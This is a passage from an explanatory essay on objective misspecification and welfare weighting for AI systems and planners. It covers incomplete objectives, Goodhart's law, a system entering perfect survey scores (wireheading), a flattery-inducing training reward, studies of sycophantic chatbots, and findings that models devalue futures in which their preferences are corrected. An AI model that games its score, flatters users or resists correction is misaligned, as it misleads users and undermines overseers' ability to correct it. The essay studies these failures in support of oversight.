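|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 7.38 |
| 50 | 50 | 7.82 |
| 80 | 20 | 7.38 |
| 99 | 1 | 4.60 |
| 99.99 | 0.01 | about 0 |

The objective's value rises at every step. Welfare also rises at first, because people began with too little comfort, but it peaks at an even split and later collapses. Someone who checked the results halfway would conclude that the objective was working well.

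The damage depends on how far health can fall. If health cannot fall below 30, the robot stops at 70 and 30, where welfare is 7.65 and people are better off than at the start. If the minimum is 20, they end up exactly as well off as they began. If health can fall towards zero, welfare falls without limit.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem generalises this. Optimising any incomplete objective eventually pushes the human's welfare below any given level if two conditions hold. First, changing the world far enough in any direction must make the result either impossible or undesirable. More exactly, for every level of welfare, the feasible states that provide at least that much must form a closed and bounded set. This is true, for example, if the attributes contribute separately to welfare and to resource use, each extra unit of an attribute uses at least some fixed amount of resources,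 and the benefit per unit of resources shrinks towards zero. Second, an attribute that the objective omits must be able to fall low enough.

"Consequences of Misaligned AI" gives the example of a system that recommends online content. The system affects advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community wellbeing. Utility is the sum of these four attributes, and their squares can add up to no more than 100. Utility is highest, at 20, when each attribute is 5. If the objective counts only revenue and engagement, weighted equally, and no attribute can fall below 0, those two rise to 7.07 each, the other two fall to 0, and utility drops to 14.1. The designers in the example leave out community wellbeing because it is extremely hard to measure, which is probably a common reason for omitting an attribute.

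In the model, lowering one attribute always helps to raise another, but real goals often support each other. Healthy workers produce more, so a system that maximised income would have a reason to keep them healthy. But it would protect health only where doing so raised income, and might do nothing for pensioners. The model also lets the robot pursue its objective as far as possible. No existing system has that much control over a society, so the theorem is better read as a warning about stronger optimisation than as a forecast.

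A longer list of goals helps, but it may never be complete. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) compare an objective function with a contract. An ideal contract would specify what to do in every situation. Real contracts usually can't, but they work because laws and social norms fill the gaps. An employee whose only written goal is to increase sales still knows not to threaten the customers. An optimiser that has only its written objective lacks those laws and norms to guide it.

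### Omitted goals, faulty proxies and wrong exchange rates

An objective that includes every goal can still fail. It may measure a goal by a faulty proxy, or measure all the goals correctly but trade them off at the wrong rate.

Suppose a government wants people to be satisfied and uses their survey answers as a proxy. Spending $1 million on public services raises both real satisfaction and the survey score by 0.01 points. Spending it on persuading people to give higher answers raises the score by 0.03 points but doesn't change satisfaction. An optimiser would spend the money on persuasion. Past data might show that answers follow satisfaction closely, but only because nobody had been trying to change the answers. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target.

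The harm from a wrong exchange rate depends on the form of the objective. Suppose the system maximises ln x + k ln y, and the correct value of k is 1. If k is 0.5, it chooses about 67 units of comfort and 33 of health, and welfare is 7.71, close to the best possible 7.82. If k is 0.1, it chooses about 91 and 9, and welfare is 6.72, lower than at the start. Leaving out a goal, which for health means setting k to 0, is therefore much worse than giving it half its proper weight.

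This tolerance disappears if the objective is a plain weighted sum, x + ky, where x is comfort and y is health. The system puts everything into comfort even when k is 0.99, because each unit moved from health to comfort still raises the total by 0.01. A 1% error in k therefore does as much damage as leaving health out of the objective.

### Each goal pursued alone

The cases in this part are thought experiments about a powerful system that maximises one goal and ignores the rest.

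A system that maximised pleasant feelings might stimulate people's brains directly (wireheading). In 1954, James Olds and Peter Milner found that rats would repeatedly press a lever to send electric current into parts of their brains. Neuroscientists have since questioned whether such stimulation always feels good or sometimes only creates a craving for more. A system that judged pleasure by how eagerly people sought it could therefore produce addicts who enjoyed very little.

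If the pleasure were real, a consistent hedonist would not object to the measure. Anyone who would refuse Nozick's experience machine would say the objective had left something out, such as contact with reality.

A system that maximises life satisfaction scores could take easier shortcuts. It could interview people by telephone instead of face to face, because people give higher answers by telephone, or it could discourage them from imagining better lives. It could also enter a 10 for everyone in the survey database, which would change nobody's life. Researchers call this wireheading too, because the system tampers with its own score.

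A system that maximises life expectancy could keep people alive in permanent comas, or confine them to their homes to prevent accidents. It could also discourage people from having children if their babies were unusually likely to die. Life expectancy at birth counts only people who are born, so this would raise the average without anyone living longer.

A system that maximised material comfort could take over all paid work and every important decision while giving people generous incomes. They would be comfortable but might feel that nothing they did was worthwhile. One reply is that people with money and free time would find purposes of their own, as many retired people do. The evidence that unemployment makes people unhappy can't settle whether they would, because it comes from societies where most other working-age people have jobs.

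A system could easily lower the recorded depression rate by changing who counts as depressed. It could raise the cut-off on the PHQ-9 questionnaire from 10 to 15, or count only people with a diagnosis and then close clinics. Under policy A in the invented example, 8% of people have depression. If doctors diagnosed only three in every eight of them, the recorded rate would be 3%, the same as policy D's, without anyone recovering.

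Developers train AI models partly by rewarding high scores, and a model's ability to interpret instructions doesn't correct a faulty score. This applies even to current language models, which can explain why someone who asks for a happier population doesn't want electrodes in people's brains. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model's answers more flattering to users. The company later said that a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings was probably one of the causes.

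### Measures that AI systems learn or apply

Since nobody can list everything that makes a life good, some researchers have tried to train models to recognise a good life from examples. In *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues used pairs of short written scenarios that people had ranked by how pleasant they were. They trained models to score the scenarios so that the more pleasant one in each pair usually scored higher. In 2022, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues extended the idea to video, using more than 60,000 clips that people had labelled for emotional response or pleasantness.

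These early wellbeing functions learned what seems pleasant to someone reading or watching, which is narrower than welfare on most theories. They also learned from fairly ordinary situations. An optimiser would search for the highest-scoring situation, which might be unlike anything in the training data, where the score means little.

*Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion* (2026) tested how well six models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, could predict the life satisfaction of people in the World Values Survey. The predictions largely preserved the differences between socioeconomic groups, but were much less spread out than the real answers. A planner who replaced surveys with such predictions could overlook the people who most need help. For example, if people who rate their lives 3 are predicted to rate them 5, a planner who gives extra weight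 to anyone below 5 will miss them.

The Flourishing AI Benchmark tests the advice that models give. In *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing*, Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues (2025) put 1,229 questions to 28 models. The questions cover seven areas: character, relationships, happiness, meaning, health, finances and faith. Some questions, such as those from medical exams, have correct answers. Others ask for advice, which language models grade while playing the part of experts. Each area's score is the geometric mean of three results: correct answers, advice on that area, and how well relevant advice on other subjects serves it. The overall score is the geometric mean of the seven area scores.

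OpenAI's o3 had the highest score, 72 out of 100, although it scored only 43 on faith. Hilliard and colleagues used a geometric mean, but this made little difference here, since the ordinary average of o3's seven scores is 73. A geometric mean penalises a low score heavily only when it is close to zero. If o3 had scored 10 on faith, its overall score would have been about 58, compared with an ordinary average of 69.

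The 28 models date from mid-2025 or earlier, some from several years earlier, and the benchmark doesn't measure what happens to people who follow the advice. Using it as a training target would also create a faulty incentive, because an answer that graders consider useless for deferring or avoiding the question gets the same minimum score as a harmful one. A developer who maximised the score might end up with a model that gives advice when it should send someone to a doctor.

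### A trial of agreeable chatbots

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence about effects on people. The researchers followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks. Some discussed personal matters every other day with a sycophantic chatbot, which supported whatever they thought. Others had a neutral chatbot that offered several perspectives, a challenging one that questioned their views, or no chatbot.

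Users of the sycophantic chatbot felt more understood and felt better after each conversation than users of the neutral one. But they were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), although they spent no less time with other people. In a separate study, 500 people tried all three chatbots without knowing which was which, and 54.6% said they most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one.

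The difference of 0.19 points is small, and Ibrahim and colleagues had planned the measure as exploratory. The study also compared two chatbots, so it doesn't show that using a chatbot makes people less satisfied than using none. Users of the neutral chatbot felt 0.56 points less understood by it than by the people in their lives, but with the sycophantic chatbot this gap was 0.13 points. People may have begun to compare their friends with a chatbot that always agreed. If so, they may have enjoyed their friends' company less, or enjoyed it just as much but rated it by a higher standard.

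Ibrahim and colleagues instructed the chatbot to be sycophantic, so the trial didn't test what an optimiser would do by itself. But a system that chose between the sycophantic and neutral versions by how users felt afterwards, or by which one they wanted to keep, would have picked the sycophantic one on either measure. It would have ignored the lower social satisfaction, because neither measure includes it.

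### The trade-offs that language models make

Language models can also make trade-offs that nobody has written down. *Utility Engineering* (2025), by Mazeika and other colleagues, gives a method for finding them. The researchers repeatedly made models choose between two outcomes and gave each outcome a utility that fitted the choices. For N units of some good X, such as lives saved in a particular country, they fitted the curve:

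- U(N) = a × ln N + b

Two quantities are worth the same when their utilities are equal. If a is 1 for both countries and b is 2.3 higher for Japan than for the United States, one Japanese life counts as much as ten American lives, because ln 10 is about 2.3. GPT-4o's choices implied roughly this exchange rate. They also implied that the model valued its own wellbeing above a middle-class American's, measured in QALYs.

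These ratios can be misleading when a is small. If a is the same for both countries, the exchange rate depends on the difference in b divided by a, so with an a of 0.2, a difference of only 0.46 produces the same tenfold rate. A small a means that the number of lives hardly affects the model's choices, so it takes a very large number of lives to outweigh even a slight preference for one country. The exchange rate is then extreme, though the model may just be insensitive to quantities.

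The method also forces a choice. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) describes a test in which GPT-4o consistently valued lives equally when it could choose a neutral option. The tenfold figure is therefore a poor summary of what the model "values". The test doesn't prove that the model is impartial in practice, because a system that allocates ambulances or budgets can't always choose the neutral option.

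*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the exchange rates depend on what a model is doing. It put the same choices to five models, either on their own or as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The broad order of outcomes stayed much the same, but the exchange rates shifted by a median factor of 2.47. A shift of that size could reverse the ranking of policies B and C, which tie when a year of life is worth about 0.07 points of satisfaction. A model that valued a year at 0.05 points would choose C, but if that rate rose by a factor of 2.47, to 0.12, the model would choose B.

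Researchers have found similar instability in choices about money:

- In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026), six models judged flights, apartments and hotels for users who had described their preferences. The dollar values that the models gave single items often disagreed with the price differences they gave when comparing two.
- *Cash or Comfort?* (2025) measured how much money models would accept on a user's behalf for waiting, travelling further, going hungry or being in pain. The price was the sum at which a model accepted half the time. Llama, Gemini and DeepSeek models accepted modest sums, while Claude and GPT-4o held out for considerably more.
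- *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time* (2026) found that the compensation models set for a one-hour delay varied with the person's country. Differences in wages could justify some of this, but a system that used such prices to decide whose delays to prevent would favour people in rich countries.

Inconsistent answers may come from changing preferences or from random mistakes. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes estimating the two separately. One part of its statistical model gives exchange rates between a payoff, inequality and environmental outcomes, while another allows for noisy choices and occasional lapses. This could keep researchers from mistaking a careless answer for a moral judgement. But *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that models' choices between investments changed with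 features that should be economically irrelevant, an effect that averaging out random mistakes doesn't remove.

It is also unclear how far these preferences guide what models do. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) found that a single ranking for each subject predicted about 94% of seven models' new choices, but that the preferences didn't act as incentives for the models' behaviour. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026), 20 models had to carry out the tasks they chose. They avoided tedious tasks and questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome, and more capable models had stronger and more coherent preferences. A model's preferences may therefore affect which tasks it takes on, even if the prospect of a preferred outcome doesn't change how it does them.

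The Center for AI Safety's *AI Values Dashboard* applies a similar method to newer models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, but it ranks people, companies and countries, not goals like income and longevity. Anyone who wants a model to choose between B and C should state the exchange rate, because the model may otherwise use a different one each time.

### A proposal to optimise for flourishing

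In August 2026 Ruan and colleagues proposed building welfare into the objectives of AI systems directly. Their formula is:

- R = αΠ + βF

Π is profit, engagement or output, F is the weighted sum of six kinds of wellbeing, and α and β are weights. They expect β to approach 1 as AI makes goods abundant.

The formula lets gains offset losses. If the six kinds have equal weights, a system that raises financial wellbeing by 12 points and lowers relational wellbeing by 6 raises F by 1 point. A large enough rise in profit can also make up for a fall in F.

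The minimum levels and other safeguards they propose are separate conditions for approving or expanding a project. Their example is an invented company that uses AI to change about 2,000 jobs. Output rises by 15% and errors fall by 12%, but workers lose autonomy, financial security and meaning in their work. The company would have to redesign the project before expanding it, whatever the total was.

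These conditions prevent large gains from hiding serious losses if people apply them and set the minimum levels high enough. But they are not part of R, so a developer who used R alone as a training reward would lose the protection. Ruan and colleagues say that their framework is not a ready-made reward function and that maximising the total should never override people's rights. This is hard to reconcile with the formula, because they also present it as something for AI systems to optimise. They have not yet set the minimum levels or tested the framework in a field trial.

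### Remedies and their limits

A threshold works like the minimum in the two-attribute example. Requiring health to stay at 30 or above changes the result from disaster to a modest improvement. But the optimiser still lowers health to 30, so the threshold has to be a level that people could accept permanently. A threshold also protects only goals that someone has thought to include, and if the measure of a goal is faulty, the true value may fall below the threshold while the measured value stays above it.

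Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider a stricter rule, under which the robot may not change any unnamed attribute. This stops the human's losses but also prevents many useful trade-offs. In the example, health would stay at 80 and comfort at 20, although people would prefer an even split. The rule is also hard to apply, because the robot would have to avoid affecting a long list of things that nobody has written down.

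Another approach is to make the system uncertain about its objective. Suppose it assigns a 10% probability to health mattering as much as comfort and a 90% probability to health not mattering at all. To maximise expected welfare, it would choose 91 for comfort and 9 for health, the same as when k is 0.1. Uncertainty prevents the worst result here but still leaves people worse off than they were at the start.

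An AI optimiser is more useful if it can learn what people want. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) mentions cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system treats what the human wants as unknown and infers it from what the human does. Such a system has a reason to ask before giving up anyone's health. But if its starting assumptions rule out the possibility that some good matters, no evidence will change them. It can also infer the wrong thing from people's choices, as the popularity of sycophantic chatbots suggests.

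Designers could also limit how hard a system optimises. In the example, stopping anywhere between 20 and 80 units of comfort leaves people better off than before, but the objective doesn't show where to stop. In 2016 Jessica Taylor suggested that a system could choose at random from, say, the best 10% of ordinary plans instead of taking the best one. Any kind of disaster is then at most ten times as likely as it would be under an ordinary plan chosen at random. That limit is reassuring only if ordinary plans are very rarely disastrous, and the method gives up some of the benefit of better plans.

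Human correction works well in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, but only because they assume that the robot lowers unnamed attributes no more than it needs to. Without that assumption, the robot might destroy a great deal of health for a tiny gain in comfort, and the only safe choice would be to switch it off at once. With it, the human can name whichever attributes currently add the most welfare per unit of resources, and change the list as conditions change. At the start of the example, a unit of comfort adds about four times as much welfare as a unit of health (1/20 against 1/80), so the human names comfort. When comfort and health are both at 50, a unit of either adds the same welfare, and the human stops the robot.

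They also show that the process leads to the best possible state if the robot keeps unnamed attributes fixed and the human always names the attributes that add the most and the least. This requires the human to know how much each attribute matters at every stage, and the robot to work slowly enough for the human to react.

It also requires the robot to accept the changes. *Utility Engineering* found that larger models gave lower utility to futures in which their own strong preferences had reversed. The researchers say this doesn't show models actively resisting correction. The doubts about forced choices also apply here.

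People may also fail to notice that anything needs correcting. Users who enjoy a sycophantic chatbot have little reason to complain about it, so someone has to measure effects that the system isn't optimising. A planner who maximised life satisfaction scores could keep separate records of friendships, sleep and deaths, and intervene if any of these got worse. But if the planner keeps adjusting the system until the records improve, the records become part of the system's target, and it may learn to improve them without improving people's lives.

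## Who should set the weights

Any planner, including a person who corrects an AI system, needs some view of how much each goal matters. Plant and colleagues complain that decision-makers rarely acknowledge the philosophical choices behind their rankings. Each person could make those choices for their own life, the public could answer a survey, or an elected body could decide. A planner could also divide its confidence among several theories of welfare.

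### Letting people choose for themselves

John Stuart Mill made the classic case for personal choice in *On Liberty* (1859). He argued that society may restrict an adult's freedom only to prevent harm to others, not for the adult's own good. He reasoned that people usually care more about their own welfare than officials do and know their own circumstances better, while officials rely on general assumptions that may not fit the case. He also thought that making choices develops abilities that are part of a good life.

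The best argument for letting people set their own weights is that people who value things differently can make different trade-offs. For example, someone who cares more about sleep than money can choose a quieter job over a better-paid one.

However, people often mispredict how they will feel. Elizabeth Dunn, Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert (2003) studied students whose university assigned them to residential houses by lottery. The students expected to be much happier in a desirable house than in an undesirable one, but a year later the two groups were about equally happy. Linda Levine and colleagues (2012) argued that such studies exaggerate the error, because people asked how they will feel in general may instead say how they will feel about the event.

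Errors of this kind are the usual argument for paternalism, or interfering with people's choices for their own good. Jonathan Gruber and Sendhil Mullainathan (2005) found that higher cigarette taxes were associated with greater happiness among Americans and Canadians who were likely to smoke. If the taxes caused the difference, they may have helped people do something they already wanted to do. Mill opposed taxing alcohol just to make it harder to get, but accepted that a government needing revenue could choose to tax it.

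Opponents of paternalism reply that a planner must predict people's feelings better than they can themselves, and must also be right that feelings are what matters. Giving people better information may be enough. In an experiment by Gilbert and colleagues (2009), women predicted their enjoyment of a speed date more accurately when they saw another woman's rating of the same man than when they saw his profile and photograph. A planner with good data on how choices turn out could publish it and let people choose for themselves.

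Mill allowed some interference with people who don't know what they are doing. If someone is about to cross an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, others may hold him back, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. If he knows the danger, they may only warn him. Philosophers call interference with uninformed or involuntary choices soft paternalism, and interference with informed, voluntary choices hard paternalism.

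Depression can make this distinction difficult to apply. A severely depressed person may refuse an effective treatment because the illness makes them believe that nothing will help. If the choice is left to them, the illness could then determine it. But if doctors treated every refusal as a symptom, depressed people could never refuse treatment.

### Choices that people can't make separately

Even if everyone chose perfectly, a government would still have to decide how to spend shared money. Suppose policy B's extra years of life come from cleaner air, and 600 people in every 1,000 would rather have A's higher income. The 400 who want cleaner air can't buy it only for themselves. Everyone would breathe it whether or not they paid, so each of the 400 would have a reason to let others pay.

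*Lessons from Applying Value of Statistical Life and Alternate Methods to Benefit–Cost* (Redfern, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives two further reasons why private choices can't settle public budgets. What people will pay depends on what they can afford, and their choices don't reflect their views about fairness.

Infants can't choose, so parents have to answer for them. Parents' answers may not reflect how much they value the child's life. One parent in a survey by the research organisation IDinsight offered to pay less for a child's medicine than for their own because children's medicines are usually cheaper.

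Future people can't choose the weights. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) gives the example of a carbon tax that makes people alive now worse off and later generations better off. Letting everyone alive now decide for themselves would leave out most of the people who benefit.

### Surveying the public

In 2019 IDinsight asked people in Kenya and Ghana how they would trade lives against income. The charity evaluator GiveWell paid for the study because it compares charities that save lives with charities that give out cash. It had previously based its exchange rate between the two on the median answer of its own staff. The best argument for a survey is that the people a programme is meant to help know more about life in their communities than the staff of an American charity do.

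The sample consisted of 1,820 adults from poor households, whose average consumption was about $330 a year. Only 44% could read and write, so interviewers used pictures to explain probabilities. They asked about trade-offs in two ways.

- **For the respondent's own household.** People imagined a disease that would kill 20 in 1,000 of them over ten years, and a medicine that would cut this to 15. They said how much they would pay for it, in instalments if they wished. According to GiveWell's *Research on Moral Weights* (2019), they offered an average of $204 for a child under five. Dividing by the 5 in 1,000 reduction in risk gives a value of about $41,000 per life.
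- **For the community.** People chose between two programmes. In the wording given in IDinsight's *Save a life or receive cash?* (2019), one saved six young children and gave $1,000 each to five very poor families. The other saved five children and gave $1,000 each to a larger number of families. Someone who switched to the second programme when it reached 35 families valued the sixth child's life at no more than 30 payments, or $30,000.

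In the community question, 54% switched to the cash programme once it reached enough families, and 8% always chose cash. The other 38% always chose to save the extra child, even when the alternative was about $10 million in cash. Some said life was sacred and could not be compared with money. Others doubted that the cash would be well spent, and a planner can learn little about the value of a life from that objection.

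The result therefore depends on how a planner combines the answers. About half of those who switched did so at $30,000 or less, so roughly 35% of the whole sample would prefer cash at that price. This rises to 62% at a high enough price, so a majority vote would produce a finite value above $30,000. An average would have no limit if the 38% who never switched meant what they said. IDinsight used a statistical model that treats everyone as having the same preferences, and estimated about $91,000. The same model gave about $14,500 for Kenya and $201,000 for Ghana, where more than half the respondents never switched. The Ghanaian figure is almost meaningless because its standard error is over $1.3 million.

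### How the wording changed the answers

People valued a young child's life at $91,000 in the community question and $41,000 in the household question. They also favoured the young much more strongly in the community question, where they valued a child about nine times as much as an adult under 40. In the household question, they valued a child under five about 1.2 times as much as an adult.

These differences need not be mistakes. IDinsight distinguishes private preferences about one's own household from moral preferences about the community. A woman may want to protect her own life almost as much as her child's and still think the village should save children first. The planner has to decide which kind of preference is relevant before choosing a question.

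Other effects are harder to defend. People who heard about the smaller reduction in risk first gave answers that implied a 35% higher value of life than people who heard about the larger one first. Only about a third knew at once that a risk of 1 in 100 is greater than 2 in 1,000. In a small pilot, making the imaginary vaccine 30 times as effective only doubled what people would pay for it, so the implied value of a life fell to a fifteenth of what it had been.

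The community question also shows how a survey can fail. When people chose between saving different age groups, the model gave a negative value to the lives of people over 40. A planner using this figure would count saving a 50-year-old as a harm. Redfern and colleagues reject that reading because nobody they interviewed argued that older lives were bad. They sensibly treat the result as a sign of a strong preference for the young, but this means they overrode the model's estimate.

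GiveWell also used its own judgement. It expresses the value of preventing a death as a number of people whose consumption would double for a year:

| Source of the weight | Child under five | Person aged five or over |
|---|---|---|
| GiveWell before the survey | 47 | 85 |
| Household question | 143 | 118 |
| Community question | 318 | 167 |
| GiveWell after the survey | 100 | 100 |

GiveWell's new weights are higher than its old ones but lower than any of the survey's. GiveWell said the change had no major effect on how it recommended dividing money between charities that year. IDinsight's *Measuring people's preferences as a case study in shifting power* says the survey pushed GiveWell to give more to health charities. By 2025 the weight for a child under five was 116, according to GiveWell's *IDinsight — Updated Beneficiary Preference Research and Pilots (2025)*.

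GiveWell then paid for new pilots in Kenya and India. Interviewers gave people more time to think and asked them to explain the questions back. IDinsight's *Advancing the measurement of beneficiary preferences through updated methods* reports that this did not make the answers more consistent. About a quarter of the Kenyan respondents still refused cash payments, however many, close to the 24% in 2019. So confusion probably does not explain all the refusals.

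A survey of preferences isn't neutral between theories of welfare. GiveWell points out that the answers matter more if welfare means getting what one wants than if it is something people can be wrong about.

### Leaving it to elected bodies

Elected bodies can examine the result of a set of weights and change it before it takes effect. In 1990 an Oregon state commission ranked medical treatments by cost-effectiveness, using quality-of-life weights based partly on a telephone survey. The first list placed some dental caps above surgery for appendicitis. After protests, the commission regrouped the treatments and moved many by hand, and the legislature decided how far down the list to fund. The federal government still rejected the plan in 1992, partly because it thought the survey weights undervalued the lives of disabled people.

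The best argument for having elected bodies set the weights is about fairness more than accuracy. People who will never agree about welfare can still accept a decision if each had an equal vote and can help remove whoever made it. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) similarly argues that the principles AI systems follow should come from fair deliberation across society.

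Elections can fail people in a minority, and infants and future people cannot vote. If most voters considered only their own likely position, A's higher income could easily win more votes than D's lower depression rate, however badly people with depression suffered.

Majorities can also be inconsistent. Suppose three equally large parties rank three of the policies like this:

| | Party 1 | Party 2 | Party 3 |
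|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | A | B | C |
| Second choice | B | C | A |
| Third choice | C | A | B |

Two parties prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. If the legislature votes between two policies and then between the winner and the third, whoever sets the order of the votes can decide the result.

### Spreading confidence over several theories

A planner who is unsure which theory of welfare is correct could follow the most likely one. The argument against this is that a 40% chance of a serious moral mistake seems worth considering, just as a doctor considers a 40% chance that a patient is allergic to a drug.

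MacAskill and colleagues call the strength of the reasons for an option its choiceworthiness. Their default rule is to maximise expected choiceworthiness. For two theories, with p as the planner's confidence in each and v as the value each gives to option x, the formula is:

- expected choiceworthiness of x = p₁ × v₁(x) + p₂ × v₂(x)

Suppose the planner has 60% confidence in a life-satisfaction theory, which measures a life by its total WELLBYs with a neutral point of 2. It has 40% confidence in an objective-list theory, simplified here to count only years without depression. To put both on one scale, the planner treats a year without depression as worth 5 WELLBYs, the same as a year at a satisfaction of 7.

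| Policy | WELLBYs per life (60%) | Years without depression (40%) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 73.6 | 387.2 |
| B | 396 | **82.7** | **403.0** |
| C | **403.2** | 67.0 | 375.8 |
| D | 384 | 77.6 | 385.6 |

B's score, for example, is 0.6 × 396 + 0.4 × 5 × 82.72, or about 403.

A majority rule selects C, because the planner has 60% confidence that C is best and 40% that B is. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) calls this rule My Favourite Option. The expected-value rule selects B, because choosing B over C loses only 7.2 WELLBYs out of about 400 on the life-satisfaction theory but gains almost 16 good years on the objective-list theory. C would have the higher expected value only if the planner were more than about 92% confident in the life-satisfaction theory.

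The majority rule's main weakness is that it ignores these stakes. My Favourite Theory, the rule of following the most likely theory, has the further problem that its answer depends on how the planner counts theories. If the 60% were split equally between life-satisfaction theories with neutral points of 2, 3 and 4, each would have only 20%. The objective-list theory would then be the most likely, and the planner would choose B despite still being 60% confident that C was best.

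### Comparing the stakes

The expected-value rule depends on assuming that a year without depression is worth 5 WELLBYs. Neither theory provides this figure, since each defines the good in its own terms. In this example the choice is fairly robust, because B ranks first at any value above about 0.7 WELLBYs. In other cases the choice could depend entirely on the conversion rate.

A planner could instead score each theory's worst policy at 0 and its best at 1, so that every theory has the same range. B then scores 0.775 and C scores 0.6. As with weighted sums, adding a bad policy can change the ranking. Adding policy F, which has a 30% depression rate, would raise C's score to 0.770. If F's rate were 33%, C would overtake B. Newberry and Ord cite work that favours equalising the variance of the theories' scores instead of their range, but note that such methods can also conflict with standard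 principles of choice.

Some theories don't provide numbers. If the objective-list theory only ranked the policies, with B first and C last, the planner would have no scores to multiply by 0.4. MacAskill and colleagues therefore recommend different rules depending on how much information the theories provide.

Maximising expected value can also let an unlikely theory dominate. Suppose the planner is 1% confident that those who always chose to save the extra child are right and no amount of income can outweigh a life. If that means a life has infinite value, the planner would have to save one more life at any cost in income, because 1% of infinity is still infinite. Philosophers call this problem fanaticism.

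### A parliament of theories

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) suggested imagining a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to the planner's confidence in it. He called this a kind of metaphor that gets things roughly right. Newberry and Ord make it more precise. Their delegates bargain believing that a lottery will decide, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes, but the option with the most votes wins. Expecting a lottery gives even a majority a reason to compromise.

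In the example, 60 delegates care about WELLBYs and 40 about years without depression. Without a deal, they expect a 60% chance of C and a 40% chance of B. That lottery yields 400.3 WELLBYs and 73.3 years without depression on average. A would yield 400 WELLBYs and 73.6 years, so the smaller group would accept it, but the larger group would narrowly refuse and C would win. If average satisfaction under A were 7.01 instead of 7.0, A would yield 400.8 WELLBYs, and both groups would prefer it to the lottery. The parliament would then choose A, while the majority rule would still choose C and the expected-value rule would still choose B.

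In a parliament of theories, the delegates never have to convert years into WELLBYs, and an extreme theory gets no extra votes for claiming that the stakes are enormous. But no survey could detect the 0.01-point difference that changes the result. A parliament of three theories can also end up in the same voting cycle as the three parties.

Newberry and Ord also point out that if the parliament takes decisions one at a time, its delegates can't give way on a matter they care little about in return for one they care about more. The parliament may then make a series of choices that is worse, according to every theory, than another series it could have chosen. Taking all decisions at once would avoid this, but nobody could work out what the parliament would decide.

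All these methods also need someone to supply the 60% and the 40%. Two equally careful planners could have different degrees of confidence in the theories and so impose different policies on the same people. A government could instead use the share of citizens who accept each theory. This would give the result some claim to public consent, but it would again leave out infants and future people.
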